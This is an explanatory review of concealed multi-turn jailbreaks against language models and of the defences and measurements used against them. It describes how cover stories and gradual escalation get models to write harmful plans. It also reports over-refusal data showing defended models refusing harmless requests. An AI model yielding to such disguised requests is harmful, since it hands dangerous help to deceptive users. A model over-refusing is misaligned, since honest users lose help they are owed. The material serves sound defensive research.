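# Defending language models against concealed multi-turn harmful requests, and what the defences cost

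## Concealed requests and how defences against them are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing, which gives it general knowledge, including a fair amount about poisons, fraud and explosives. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In safety training, the part that teaches refusal, the developer shows the model dangerous requests together with the replies it should give, and the model learns to refuse similar requests that were not in its training. The model still keeps most of its knowledge of these subjects. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that the model provides what safety training should have made it withhold.

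Whether a model refuses depends a good deal on a request's apparent purpose. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about 100 harmful actions in two ways. The model refused every time when asked how to carry out the action, but gave a definition in 96% of cases when asked what the action was. Most people would want roughly that behaviour, but a dishonest user can learn from it to manipulate a request's apparent purpose.

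A concealed multi-turn request hides a harmful aim behind an innocent reason or a series of harmless-looking steps, spread over several turns. (A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it.) A blunt request states the aim in a single message. For example, a user might say they want to stop an acquaintance who seems to be preparing a crime, and the model gives sensible advice about safety and the police. A few turns later, the user asks what the criminal's plan would look like, supposedly to compare it with what they have seen, and the model writes the plan. The user has said nothing openly malicious but has obtained a document that a blunt request would not have produced.

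In Jiang and colleagues' account, a model's reply depends on the scenario, the task and the intent that the model infers from those two. The inferred intent is the real one in an honest conversation, but in a concealed request the user declares an intent that passes the safety check, and the model never checks the real one. The protective story is only one way to do this. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, uses seven methods, including a slow drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one and arguments built on a false premise.

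Honest people also phrase requests this way, which makes defences hard to design. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper gives a protective reason and then asks about criminal techniques, and a model should answer.

### Where a defence can act

A developer can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, by training it further on dialogues where the right reply to a concealed request is a refusal. One common technique is preference training, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Other methods target the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while it reads and writes. These methods usually change the weights too, but the training aims to stop harmful material from producing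 the activations that lead to a harmful answer.

Instructions take less work. A developer can tell the model to be careful in a system prompt, a standing text placed before every conversation. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how such an instruction affected a small model from the French company Mistral. Without the system prompt, the model complied with even the most unsafe prompts in their test and fully refused 0.8% of the safe ones. Adding it made unsafe answers less frequent and raised full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%.

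Two further defences operate outside the model. The first is a guard model, a separate model that reads the conversation and flags or blocks it, such as Meta's widely used Llama Guard. Some guards judge each message alone, while a session-level guard carries information forward from earlier turns. The second is monitoring by the company that runs the service, which can track use across many conversations and accounts and suspend a customer. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine can leave out the system prompt, the guard and the monitoring, so protection for downloadable models has to come mostly from changes inside the model.

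Researchers built many of these methods to stop single-message jailbreaks. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that defences against multi-turn attacks had received less study, and that the older methods might also work against these attacks. Three measurements are needed to find out whether they do and what side effects they have.

### Attack success, over-refusal and general ability

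The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and researchers report it as the share of harmless test prompts refused. General ability is the model's score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding or instruction following.

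In an invented example, a team sends 200 attacks to a defended model and 40 obtain a harmful answer, an ASR of 20%. The team then sends 250 harmless prompts and the model refuses 25, an over-refusal rate of 10%. With only 200 attacks, chance alone makes the ASR uncertain by five to six percentage points either way, so a rival defence that scored 17% on a similar sample would not be clearly better.

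A model that returns the same apology to every prompt has an ASR of 0 out of 200, a perfect score, and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Röttger and colleagues call such a model perfectly harmless and completely useless. Real defences can move towards this extreme, and Lu and colleagues argue that a very high over-refusal rate makes a low ASR untrustworthy, because the model may be refusing prompts indiscriminately. Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, found that many jailbreak defences sharply raised false refusals, in some cases to about three times the earlier rate.

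Four sets of harmless prompts recur in this literature:

- XSTest has 250 safe prompts, written by hand, that superficially resemble unsafe ones (how to "kill" a computer process, for instance), plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.
- OKTest has 300 safe questions containing harmful-sounding words. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, generated them with GPT-4 and checked them by hand.
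- OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten sensitive categories, which a language model made by rewriting toxic requests into safe ones. It includes a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts come with it to catch models that answer everything.
- PHTest has 3,260 machine-generated prompts that look harmful. Its makers labelled 2,069 of them harmless and 1,191 controversial.

The controversial label in PHTest matters because refusing a prompt whose purpose is unclear may be a developer's choice, while refusing a plainly harmless one is a fault. By 2024 XSTest had become easy enough that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, answered nearly all of it properly, so a model can do well on XSTest and still do poorly on harder prompts. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, where the model objects and then answers anyway. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, fully refused 38% of their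 safe prompts under its original system prompt and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38% if only full refusals count and nearly 60% if partial ones count too.

All four sets consist of single prompts, so none includes the honest counterpart of a concealed request, in which a person truthfully explains over several messages why they need sensitive information.

For general ability the usual tests are these:

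- MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields and up to ten options each.
- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems in words, each needing several steps, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected.
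- HumanEval has short programming tasks, and the grader runs the model's code to see whether it works.
- AlpacaEval has everyday instructions. A language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
- MT-Bench has two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, with a language model grading the answers.

Wang and colleagues tried 24 ways of wording the prompt and found that MMLU scores varied by 4 to 5 points, and MMLU-Pro scores by about 2. A one-point gap between two papers is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, though a one-point drop within one paper, under identical prompts, is somewhat stronger evidence.

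A steady MMLU score is also weak evidence that a model remains useful, because the scoring does not identify refusals. In the original procedure, each prompt ends at the word "Answer:", and the grader takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model considers most probable as its answer. The model writes no text, so it cannot refuse, and a model that refuses every request in ordinary use could in principle keep its score. On MMLU-Pro, the model writes out its reasoning, but the grading script picks an option at random when it finds no answer letter. A refusal is then scored as a random guess, and readers cannot tell from the total score whether the model refused or did not know the answer.

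Exam questions also seldom touch the subjects that set off refusals. Shi and colleagues gave seven models questions from two ordinary question-answering sets, and the models refused none of them. The same models refused between 7% and 57% of the questions in OKTest. A team that checked only the ordinary questions would have reported no over-refusal. An unchanged knowledge score shows that a defended model has kept its knowledge, but a separate test is needed to show whether it will answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

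### Scripted attacks, live attacks and the judge

An ASR also depends on how the attacker behaves. In a replayed attack, the tester sends prewritten user messages regardless of how the model replies. In an adaptive attack, the attacker, usually another language model, changes its next message in response to the target model's replies.

Red Queen is a replayed attack, in which Jiang and colleagues supplied the whole prepared scenario and judged the response. The user's scripted lines can fail to fit the assistant's replies. In one Red Queen dialogue that Lu and colleagues print, the assistant declines to help, and the user's next line accepts an offer of help that the assistant never made. A human attacker would have noticed and tried something else. Replay takes little effort and gives every model the same words. But a defence that has learned to recognise the script will look stronger than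 it is, and a low ASR on replayed attacks is little evidence of how the defence would fare against a patient attacker.

Lu and colleagues used both kinds. They replayed Red Queen and ActorAttack, whose prewritten questions approach the harmful subject through people and things connected with it. They also ran Crescendo, which escalates step by step, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing each message in response to the last reply. A result from an adaptive attack is closer to real misuse, but it holds only for an attacker of that skill. SafeDialBench falls between the two kinds, because human annotators wrote its dialogues by adapting each message to a live chatbot's answers, but Cao and colleagues then tested other models on the fixed history.

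Finally, the choice of judge can change ASR more than a defence does. Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled 100 attacks with the models' answers and had three people label each answer. The three agreed on every label. They then tested four existing judges on the same answers, along with their own judging prompt, which told a language model to look for detailed plans or suspicious hints. Llama Guard missed 75% of the harmful answers, while Llama-3-70B with the new prompt missed 6%.

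One judge, a classifier based on the older language model BERT, flagged nothing and still agreed with the humans 33% of the time, so about 33 of the answers were harmless and 67 harmful. With these counts and the published error rates, one can calculate the ASR that each judge would have reported for the same 100 conversations.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | ASR it would report |
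|---|---|---|---|
| Three human annotators | reference | reference | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B, new prompt | 6% | 0% | about 63% |
| GPT-4o, new prompt | 6% | 6% | about 65% |
| List of refusal keywords | 39% | 9% | about 44% |
| GPT-4o, earlier prompt | 72% | 0% | about 19% |
| Llama Guard | 75% | 3% | about 18% |
| BERT-based classifier | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the error came from the style of the answers. Models often wrote a usable plan but added warnings to it. The keyword list treated the word "illegal" as a sign of refusal. With the earlier prompt, GPT-4o rated one answer 1, the lowest harm rating, but rated it 10 after the researchers deleted the cautionary sentences. The researchers suspect that Llama Guard erred because of the answers' length, since it was trained on short questions and answers.

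Llama Guard's weakness was specific to the long, hedged plans that this attack produces. On 300 other pairs of prompts and answers, from a public collection called JailbreakBench, it missed only 6.3% of the harmful answers and agreed with the labels 85% of the time, against 87% for the new prompt with Llama-3. The BERT-based classifier, which had flagged nothing in the first sample, flagged every harmless answer in the second.

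Refusals are easier to judge. Cui and colleagues used both keyword matching and GPT-4 to judge samples from two models, and the two methods' results differed by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for the other.

Using the same judge before and after a defence removes only part of the problem. Suppose a judge misses three quarters of harmful answers and the true ASR falls from 60% to 20%. The measured ASR will fall from 15% to 5%, which is the correct proportional drop but makes the undefended model look fairly safe. If the defence also teaches the model to add more warnings, the judge may miss a larger share of harmful answers afterwards, in which case some of the apparent improvement will be measurement error.

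Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 19.8% for Red Queen on undefended Llama-3-8B, while Lu and colleagues report 25% for the same attack and model. The second team used different harmful requests and a different judge, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, and either difference could explain the five-point gap.

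## 2024: refusals that hold for one message fail over several

By the summer of 2024, defences against jailbreaks looked strong in published tests. Researchers usually ran a set of automated attacks, each contained in a single message, and counted the harmful answers. Several new defences had brought that count close to zero. Gray Swan AI reported that its closed model Cygnet had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for every attack that did not tamper with the model's internals. Few of these tests included conversations of several messages, although most people use chatbots that way.

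### Human testers against four defences

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked Cygnet and three other defended versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B by chatting with them. Cygnet and representation rerouting (RR) both use circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations behind a harmful answer so that the model stops or produces gibberish. Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches the model to refuse even while the trainers disturb its activations. DERTA teaches it to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

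The testers worked through 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per task and, like an ordinary user, could not see inside the model. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started over. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and a third tester could try again if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o then rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes the reviewers had accepted, so the reported success rates for human testers are probably a little low. For comparison, the team ran six automated single-message attacks on the three open defences and took the automated attack results for Cygnet from its developers.

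| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

A successful attack took about 13 to 17 minutes on average. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, but the other three had seemed nearly impossible to break that way. Cygnet had the lowest ASR of the four against automated attacks, yet the testers broke it more often than RR, so automated results did not predict how well a defence would hold up against people.

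These results do not prove that the extra turns made the attacks succeed. People wrote the human attacks, adjusted them to the model's replies and could spread them over a conversation, so they differed from the automated attacks in several ways. About 92% of the successful attacks on the HarmBench tasks used more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not test how many would have worked if the testers had been limited to a single message. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, raises a similar problem with automated methods, since an attack with a higher ASR may have been allowed more attempts.

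Some testers also complained about the defended models in an optional survey. One said that RR could produce gibberish when asked something as mild as what doctors do, once its answer mentioned disease. Another found all the models too safe and would look for an alternative to any of them. A few comments are not enough to estimate an over-refusal rate, but they are an early sign of the problem that researchers measured for circuit breaking in February 2025.

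### Separating concealment from the number of turns

The Red Queen experiments followed in September 2024 and came closer to isolating the cause. Jiang and colleagues extracted an action from each of 1,400 harmful questions, 100 from each of 14 categories. They combined these actions with 40 scenarios that Llama-3.1-70B wrote around the protective story, producing 56,000 dialogues. They tested ten models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

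Across dialogues of three, four and five turns, the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.8% of the time on Llama3-8B. The other eight models ranged from 26.4% for Qwen2-7B to 68.3% for Llama3-70B. Direct requests for the same actions succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. The 87.6% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's result for three-turn dialogues alone.

The judge counted any plan on the topic that could help someone commit a crime, so the 82% ASR for GPT-4o is not the rate at which it gave working instructions for serious crimes. Some of the 1,400 actions were minor, such as swearing, and one plan that the paper prints as harmful, from Qwen2-7B, is partly incoherent. The comparison with direct requests is still informative because both used the same actions.

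Jiang and colleagues then tested concealment alone by merging all the user's lines into one message. They tested multiple turns alone by repeating a plain request over three turns, with a stock reply from the assistant in between. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each version and for the five-turn attack.

| Model | Direct request | Repeated over three turns | Concealed, one message | Concealed, three turns | Concealed, five turns |
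|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 10.9 | 1.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 29.6 | 38.3 | 54.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.6 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 23.0 | 25.1 | 36.6 | 28.0 | 46.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 36.8 | 13.4 | 23.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 20.4 | 52.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 2.3 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 37.6 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2.4 | 8.2 | 23.8 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
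| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 1.5 | 49.1 | 30.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 0.9 | 64.7 | 87.6 | 85.2 |

On GPT-4o, repeating the request raised the attack success rate (ASR) only from 0.6% to 0.9%, while concealing it behind the false story in a single message raised the ASR to 64.7%. Spreading the story over three turns added 23 points. Concealment alone raised the ASR on all ten models, whereas repetition alone never added more than 6 points and lowered the ASR by nearly 10 points on Qwen2-7B.

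Extra turns could also make the attack less effective. Three models gave fewer harmful answers to the three-turn version than to the single message: Llama3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8×22B. The effect was therefore not limited to small models. Dialogues longer than three turns drew more harmful answers than the single message from GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8×22B, but the single message remained the most effective version on Llama3-8B.

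The test of turns without concealment covered only a user who keeps asking for the same thing. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks that includes its own experiments, compared this persistence with a gradual approach that starts from a safe topic. The two kinds of conversation were about equally long, and the content of the earlier messages affected the ASR far more than their number did. On GPT-4o, the ASR was 12% for a direct request, 18% for persistence and 71% for the gradual approach. On Llama-3.3-70B, the most resistant of the four models, the corresponding rates were 5%, 9% and 44%.

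A defence that only counts turns would therefore do little good. If a provider made its filter stricter after the third message, the stricter filter would rarely be needed against users who repeat a blunt request, because GPT-4o already refused nearly all of those. It would also miss a concealed request made in a single message. Most of the extra refusals would affect honest people having long conversations. A guard that tracks the content of earlier turns has more evidence to use, but it must also check, from the first message onwards, whether the stated reason requires the information requested.

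Spreading a request over several messages still helps many attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark that compares the same harmful aims in single-message and multi-turn form, found more failures in the multi-turn form. Its single messages came from a program that generates adversarial prompts, though, so the two forms may also differ in how well they hide the aim. In *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested newer models, an automated attacker held 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and four of the conversations produced a harmful answer. Three of those four, however, did so in the first round, after the attacker gave a false, innocent-sounding reason for asking. Fifteen conversations are too few to estimate a rate for any model, but they show that a false reason could still work in 2026 without any build-up.

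*AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for security testing, reran 25 of the Red Queen dialogues on nine open models, most of them newer than those in the original experiment. With the user's messages fixed, human checkers found harmful content in 19 of 225 final answers, about 8%. When a small language model rewrote the later messages to fit the target's replies, they found it in 108, or 48%. (The paper's text gives 7% and 47%, slightly below its own counts.) The 8% cannot be compared with the 2024 scores because the judging standard was different.

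### Why the refusals failed

Jiang and colleagues argue that language models are poor at inferring what a user privately wants. People do this constantly, using an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A police officer who hears a worried citizen ask for a complete bomb-making plan, supposedly for comparison, would wonder why the citizen needs one. The jump in ASR from concealment alone fits this explanation, but it could also occur if the model's activations register the harm without triggering a refusal. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking inside the model.

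Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested Crescendo, the attack that escalates step by step, on Llama-3-8B and its RR version. In automated attacks with ten harmful aims, 64.2% of attempts succeeded on the original model and 54.2% on the RR version. RR's developers had reported an average attack success rate of 3.8% on single-message attacks not included in its training.

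The team then examined five successful conversations. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on the model's activations as it processed harmful and harmless answers to single messages, and the probe told the two apart with over 99% accuracy on new examples. Next they took the harmful answer that ended each Crescendo conversation and had the model process it again, unchanged, after different amounts of the preceding conversation. As they included more of the conversation, the probe generally classified a smaller share of the answer as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request, the share rose again.

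So the model represented the same harmful text as less harmful when it followed a harmless-looking conversation. Circuit breaking depends on the activations that harmful text produces, which may be why it failed here. Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each whole conversation into a single user message and got nearly identical results. As in the Red Queen experiments, the content mattered more than the division into turns. Hiding the model's own earlier replies increased the harmful share in some conversations and hardly changed it in others.

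Five conversations with two versions of one model give only weak support for a general theory. The probe was also trained only on single messages, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it might have responded to some difference other than harmfulness.

In a broader study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined three models of seven to nine billion parameters under three kinds of attack, including Crescendo. They compared activations at the end of the user's message in harmful and harmless conversations. The two became easier to tell apart as the turns went on, and were easiest to tell apart with the full history present. But the activation pattern that marked a conversation as harmful had little in common with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a rough stand-in for refusal. This suggests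 that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but that refusal is only loosely connected to it.

The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer with a detector trained on single messages, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's message and got their clearest results from patterns learned on whole conversations. Both found that patterns of harm learned from single messages carry over poorly to conversations. They disagree about the effect of merging a conversation into one message, which made almost no difference in the 2025 study but generally made harm harder to detect in the 2026 one.

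Gradual escalation, then, probably does not work only because models fail to infer intent. But the 2026 results are only correlations, and the later messages of an attack may be easier to classify because they are more explicit. Neither study included Red Queen's protective stories, so poor inference may still explain why those work.

Model size is another possible factor. In all five pairs of smaller and larger models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the larger one had the higher overall ASR, such as 68.3% against 19.8% for Llama 3 and 49.2% against 26.4% for Qwen2. They suggest that as models get larger, their abilities grow faster than safety training can cover. A large model can follow a long false scenario and write the plan it calls for, while a small one loses track. The team found that some of the small models' plans were meaningless, and many failed attacks produced a plan for something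 harmless rather than a refusal. Part of the small models' apparent safety was therefore incompetence, which could easily disappear if a developer improved the model.

The single-message scores support this account. With the whole story in one message, Llama3-8B had a higher ASR than Llama3-70B (36.8% against 20.4%), and Llama3.1-70B had a slightly higher one than Llama3.1-405B. The larger Llama models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones only when the story ran over several turns, as one would expect if their weakness came from following a conversation well. Poor inference alone also does not easily explain the results, because the models that presumably infer intent best have the highest overall ASR.

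A model's training, though, evidently matters more than its size. In the adaptive version of the *AVISE* retest, the human checkers found harmful answers to 17 of the 25 attacks on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 16 of 25 on one with 70 billion. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion, gave harmful answers to only two.

Li, Han and colleagues point out that developers often teach refusal with short, single-turn conversations, so a model may never have been trained on a harmful request spread over several messages. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) provides some support for this explanation in models that handle images as well as text. Models with single-turn safety training did well on single-turn tests but lost more than 40% of their safety on multi-turn ones. A model trained on multi-turn dialogues did well on both, although the developers of that training method made the comparison.

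But a lack of multi-turn examples cannot explain why GPT-4o failed on 64.7% of concealed requests that came in one message. Its training may have lacked examples of harmful requests with a respectable reason attached, whatever the number of turns. Not all researchers treat multi-turn data as essential. The training method *TRACE* (October 2026) uses only single-turn examples and aims to resist multi-turn attacks by changing what the training rewards and penalises.

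## September 2024: Red Queen Guard trains models on concealed dialogues

Models may fail on concealed requests because their safety training contained none. Jiang and colleagues tried adding some in the paper that introduced the Red Queen attack. They collected dialogues in which the attack had worked, had a model write a better final answer to each, and trained three Llama models to prefer the better answer. They named the training data Red Queen Guard, and later researchers also use the name for the trained models.

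### Building the training set

Each Red Queen dialogue is a fixed story with a blank for the harmful action. The user has one of ten roles, such as teacher, detective, priest or neighbour, and each role has dialogues of four lengths, which makes 40 scenarios. For every combination of scenario and the 14 harm categories, Jiang and colleagues sampled 20 attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from Llama3.1-70B, or 11,200 in all.

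That harmful answer became the rejected half of a preference pair, and Llama3.1-405B wrote the preferred half. The researchers chose the 405B model because they expected it to write better answers than the 70B model. But about half of the Red Queen attacks succeeded against the 405B model itself, so the researchers added an instruction warning it that the user seemed to want a plan with harmful intent. They told it to give no plan, not even a fictional one, to explain why the action was illegal, and to relate its reply to the user's job or relationship. The 405B model therefore did not have to detect the harmful intent on its own. Training then pushes other models to give the same kind of answer without the warning.

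This instruction is a poor fit for the more trivial of the 1,400 actions, such as target practice at ducks. A preferred answer that explains why such an action is illegal may teach a model to refuse subjects it could reasonably discuss.

The sampling rule also seems inconsistent with the attack results. When the user played a worried parent, Llama3.1-70B gave harmful answers to only 20.6% of the attacks, and attacks in some categories, such as hate speech, worked poorly in every scenario. Each combination of scenario and category has 100 dialogues, so some combinations almost certainly had fewer than 20 successes in a single run. The researchers may have run those dialogues again, since the models' answers vary, or they may have sampled less evenly than they describe.

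### The DPO loss

Jiang and colleagues trained the models with DPO, a method that Rafailov and colleagues had introduced. A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one preference pair, the standard DPO loss is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the conversation up to and including the user's last message.
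- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. In Red Queen Guard, y⁺ is the safe answer from the 405B model and y⁻ is the harmful plan from the 70B model.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y after conversation x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a larger β, a small shift in probabilities already brings the loss close to zero, and training has less reason to shift them further.
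- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reference model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.02 and the harmful plan a probability of 0.08. (These numbers are invented. Real answers are hundreds of words long and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios.) When training starts, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693.

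After some training, the probability of the safe answer has risen to 0.06 and that of the harmful plan has fallen to 0.02. The ratios are now 3 and 0.25, and their logarithms are about 1.10 and −1.39, a difference of 2.48. Multiplying this by a β of 0.1 gives 0.248, and σ(0.248) is about 0.562. The loss is −log 0.562, or about 0.577. It has fallen because the model is now more likely to give the safe answer and less likely to give the plan.

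The same loss could come from a worse model. If the safe answer had fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 and the harmful plan from 0.08 to 0.0033, the difference between the logarithms would again be 2.48. The model would be less likely to give the safe answer than before training, and it would put more probability on answers that appear in neither half of the pair. A low loss therefore does not guarantee that a trained model writes the safe answer, so researchers have to test what it writes.

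Every conversation in Red Queen Guard is an attack, and the preferred answer is always a refusal, so the training loss never penalises a model for refusing a harmless request.

### Training settings

Jiang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. They used a rank of 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million numbers, a rank-4 addition has about 33,000, or 0.2% as many.

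Training made three passes through the data on three machines with Nvidia A100 chips. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.00001, and each adjustment combined the corrections from two batches of examples. The researchers kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on part of the training set. They do not report the value of β. Such a small addition and such a low learning rate should leave most of the model's knowledge intact.

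### Results on Red Queen attacks and two benchmarks

The researchers tested the trained models on 5,539 attacks, about a tenth of the original 56,000. They also ran MMLU-Pro, with five worked examples in each prompt, and AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 supplied the reference answers and chose the winners.

| Model | Extra training data | ASR | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
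| Llama3.1-8B | none | 19.8% | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Red Queen Guard | 1.2% | 48.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | none | 37.9% | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Red Queen Guard and HH-RLHF | 26.0% | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Red Queen Guard | 1.3% | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Llama3.1-405B | none | 50.2% | 64.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama3.1-405B | Red Queen Guard | 0.1% | 64.2 | 32.1 |

On this test, the defence stopped nearly all of the attacks. The 405B model had the highest attack success rate before training and the lowest afterwards, possibly because it had written the preferred answers itself and so only had to learn to give them without the warning.

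MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most 0.3 points. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.8 points on the 8B model and rose by 1.9 on the 70B model. Nothing about the defence should make the 70B model better at following everyday instructions, so shifts of about two points are probably noise. The 8B model may still have got slightly worse, but checking this would require repeated training runs. Neither benchmark measures over-refusal.

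### Why the mixed training data worked so poorly

HH-RLHF is a public Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot answers in which people chose the better answer in each pair. Jiang and colleagues trained the 70B model on Red Queen Guard combined with 11,512 pairs from the harmlessness section of HH-RLHF. The attack success rate fell from 37.9% to 26.0%, about a third of the reduction from training on Red Queen Guard alone.

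They blame an unclear training signal. The people who made HH-RLHF judged harm by their own intuitions, so its pairs follow no single standard. A model trained on both datasets also has to meet two different standards, because the preferred answer in Red Queen Guard is always a refusal with an explanation, whereas in HH-RLHF it is whichever answer a particular person found less harmful.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on HH-RLHF alone or trying other proportions. Dilution alone is unlikely to be the cause, because three epochs of mixed training would still have shown the model every Red Queen pair three times. The choice of the final version may have contributed. If the researchers chose it by its loss on mixed data, inconsistent HH-RLHF pairs could have favoured a version that had not yet learned much from Red Queen Guard. A rank-4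 addition may also have been too small to fit both datasets.

The result matters in practice because developers normally train a model on safety data from many sources, whereas the 1.3% comes from training on Red Queen dialogues alone.

### Checking the figures

Jiang and colleagues state in the abstract that the ASR after training is below 1%, but only the 405B model's result is that low. The other two models' results are 1.2% and 1.3%, and in the body of the paper they write "around 1.0". The average of the three results is 0.87%, which may explain the figure in the abstract. They kept the claim in the version published in July 2025.

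The difference is too small to matter much. On 5,539 attacks, an ASR of 1.2% is about 66 answers flagged as harmful, and chance makes the rate uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. The judge's mistakes could account for all 66. It flagged none of the roughly 33 harmless answers in the Red Queen sample that people had labelled, but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones in the JailbreakBench sample. If it wrongly flagged just over 1% of harmless answers here, the ASR would be 1.2% even if the model had given no harmful answers.

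The baseline for the 8B model is more doubtful. Jiang and colleagues describe all three models as members of the Llama 3.1 family, but the ten models in their main experiment included the older Llama3-8B, not Llama3.1-8B. The older model had an ASR of 19.79%, and the 19.8% given for the undefended "Llama3.1-8B" looks like the same number, rounded. Either the researchers borrowed the older model's baseline, or they trained the older model and mislabelled it. If they borrowed the baseline, the size of the drop on the 8B model is unknown, but the final 1.2% is unaffected.

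The other two baselines also match the main experiment to the first decimal place. All three "before" figures therefore seem to come from the full set of multi-turn attacks, while the "after" figures come from the sample of 5,539. This makes the comparison less direct than it looks, because the training set took only attacks that had succeeded. Llama3.1-70B gave harmful answers to about 19,600 of the 56,000 dialogues. With 11,200 of those set aside for training, about 8,400 successes would remain among 44,800 dialogues, an ASR of 19%. If the test attacks came from this remainder, a fair baseline for the 70B model would be nearer 19% than 37.9%. (It would probably be somewhat higher than 19%, because an attack that failed once can succeed on another try.)

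If the researchers instead drew the test set from all 56,000 attacks, about a fifth of the test set, or 1,100 attacks, would also have been in the training set. The paper does not specify which they did. A drop from 19% to 1.3% would still be large, so the defence clearly worked on this attack.

### The test reuses the training stories

A larger problem is that the test closely resembles the training data. The training set has 20 dialogues from every combination, so it must include all 40 scenarios, and every test dialogue reuses one of them. The wording is also the same, including the assistant's scripted replies and the user's final request. Only the harmful action changes, and most actions are three to five words long.

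Most of the actions had probably appeared in training as well. Each of the 1,400 actions is used in all 40 scenarios, and the training set included about a fifth of the dialogues from each scenario. Random sampling would have included each action eight times on average and missed almost none. Sampling only successful attacks would have missed more of the actions that rarely worked, but a typical test dialogue still combines a scenario and an action that both appeared in training.

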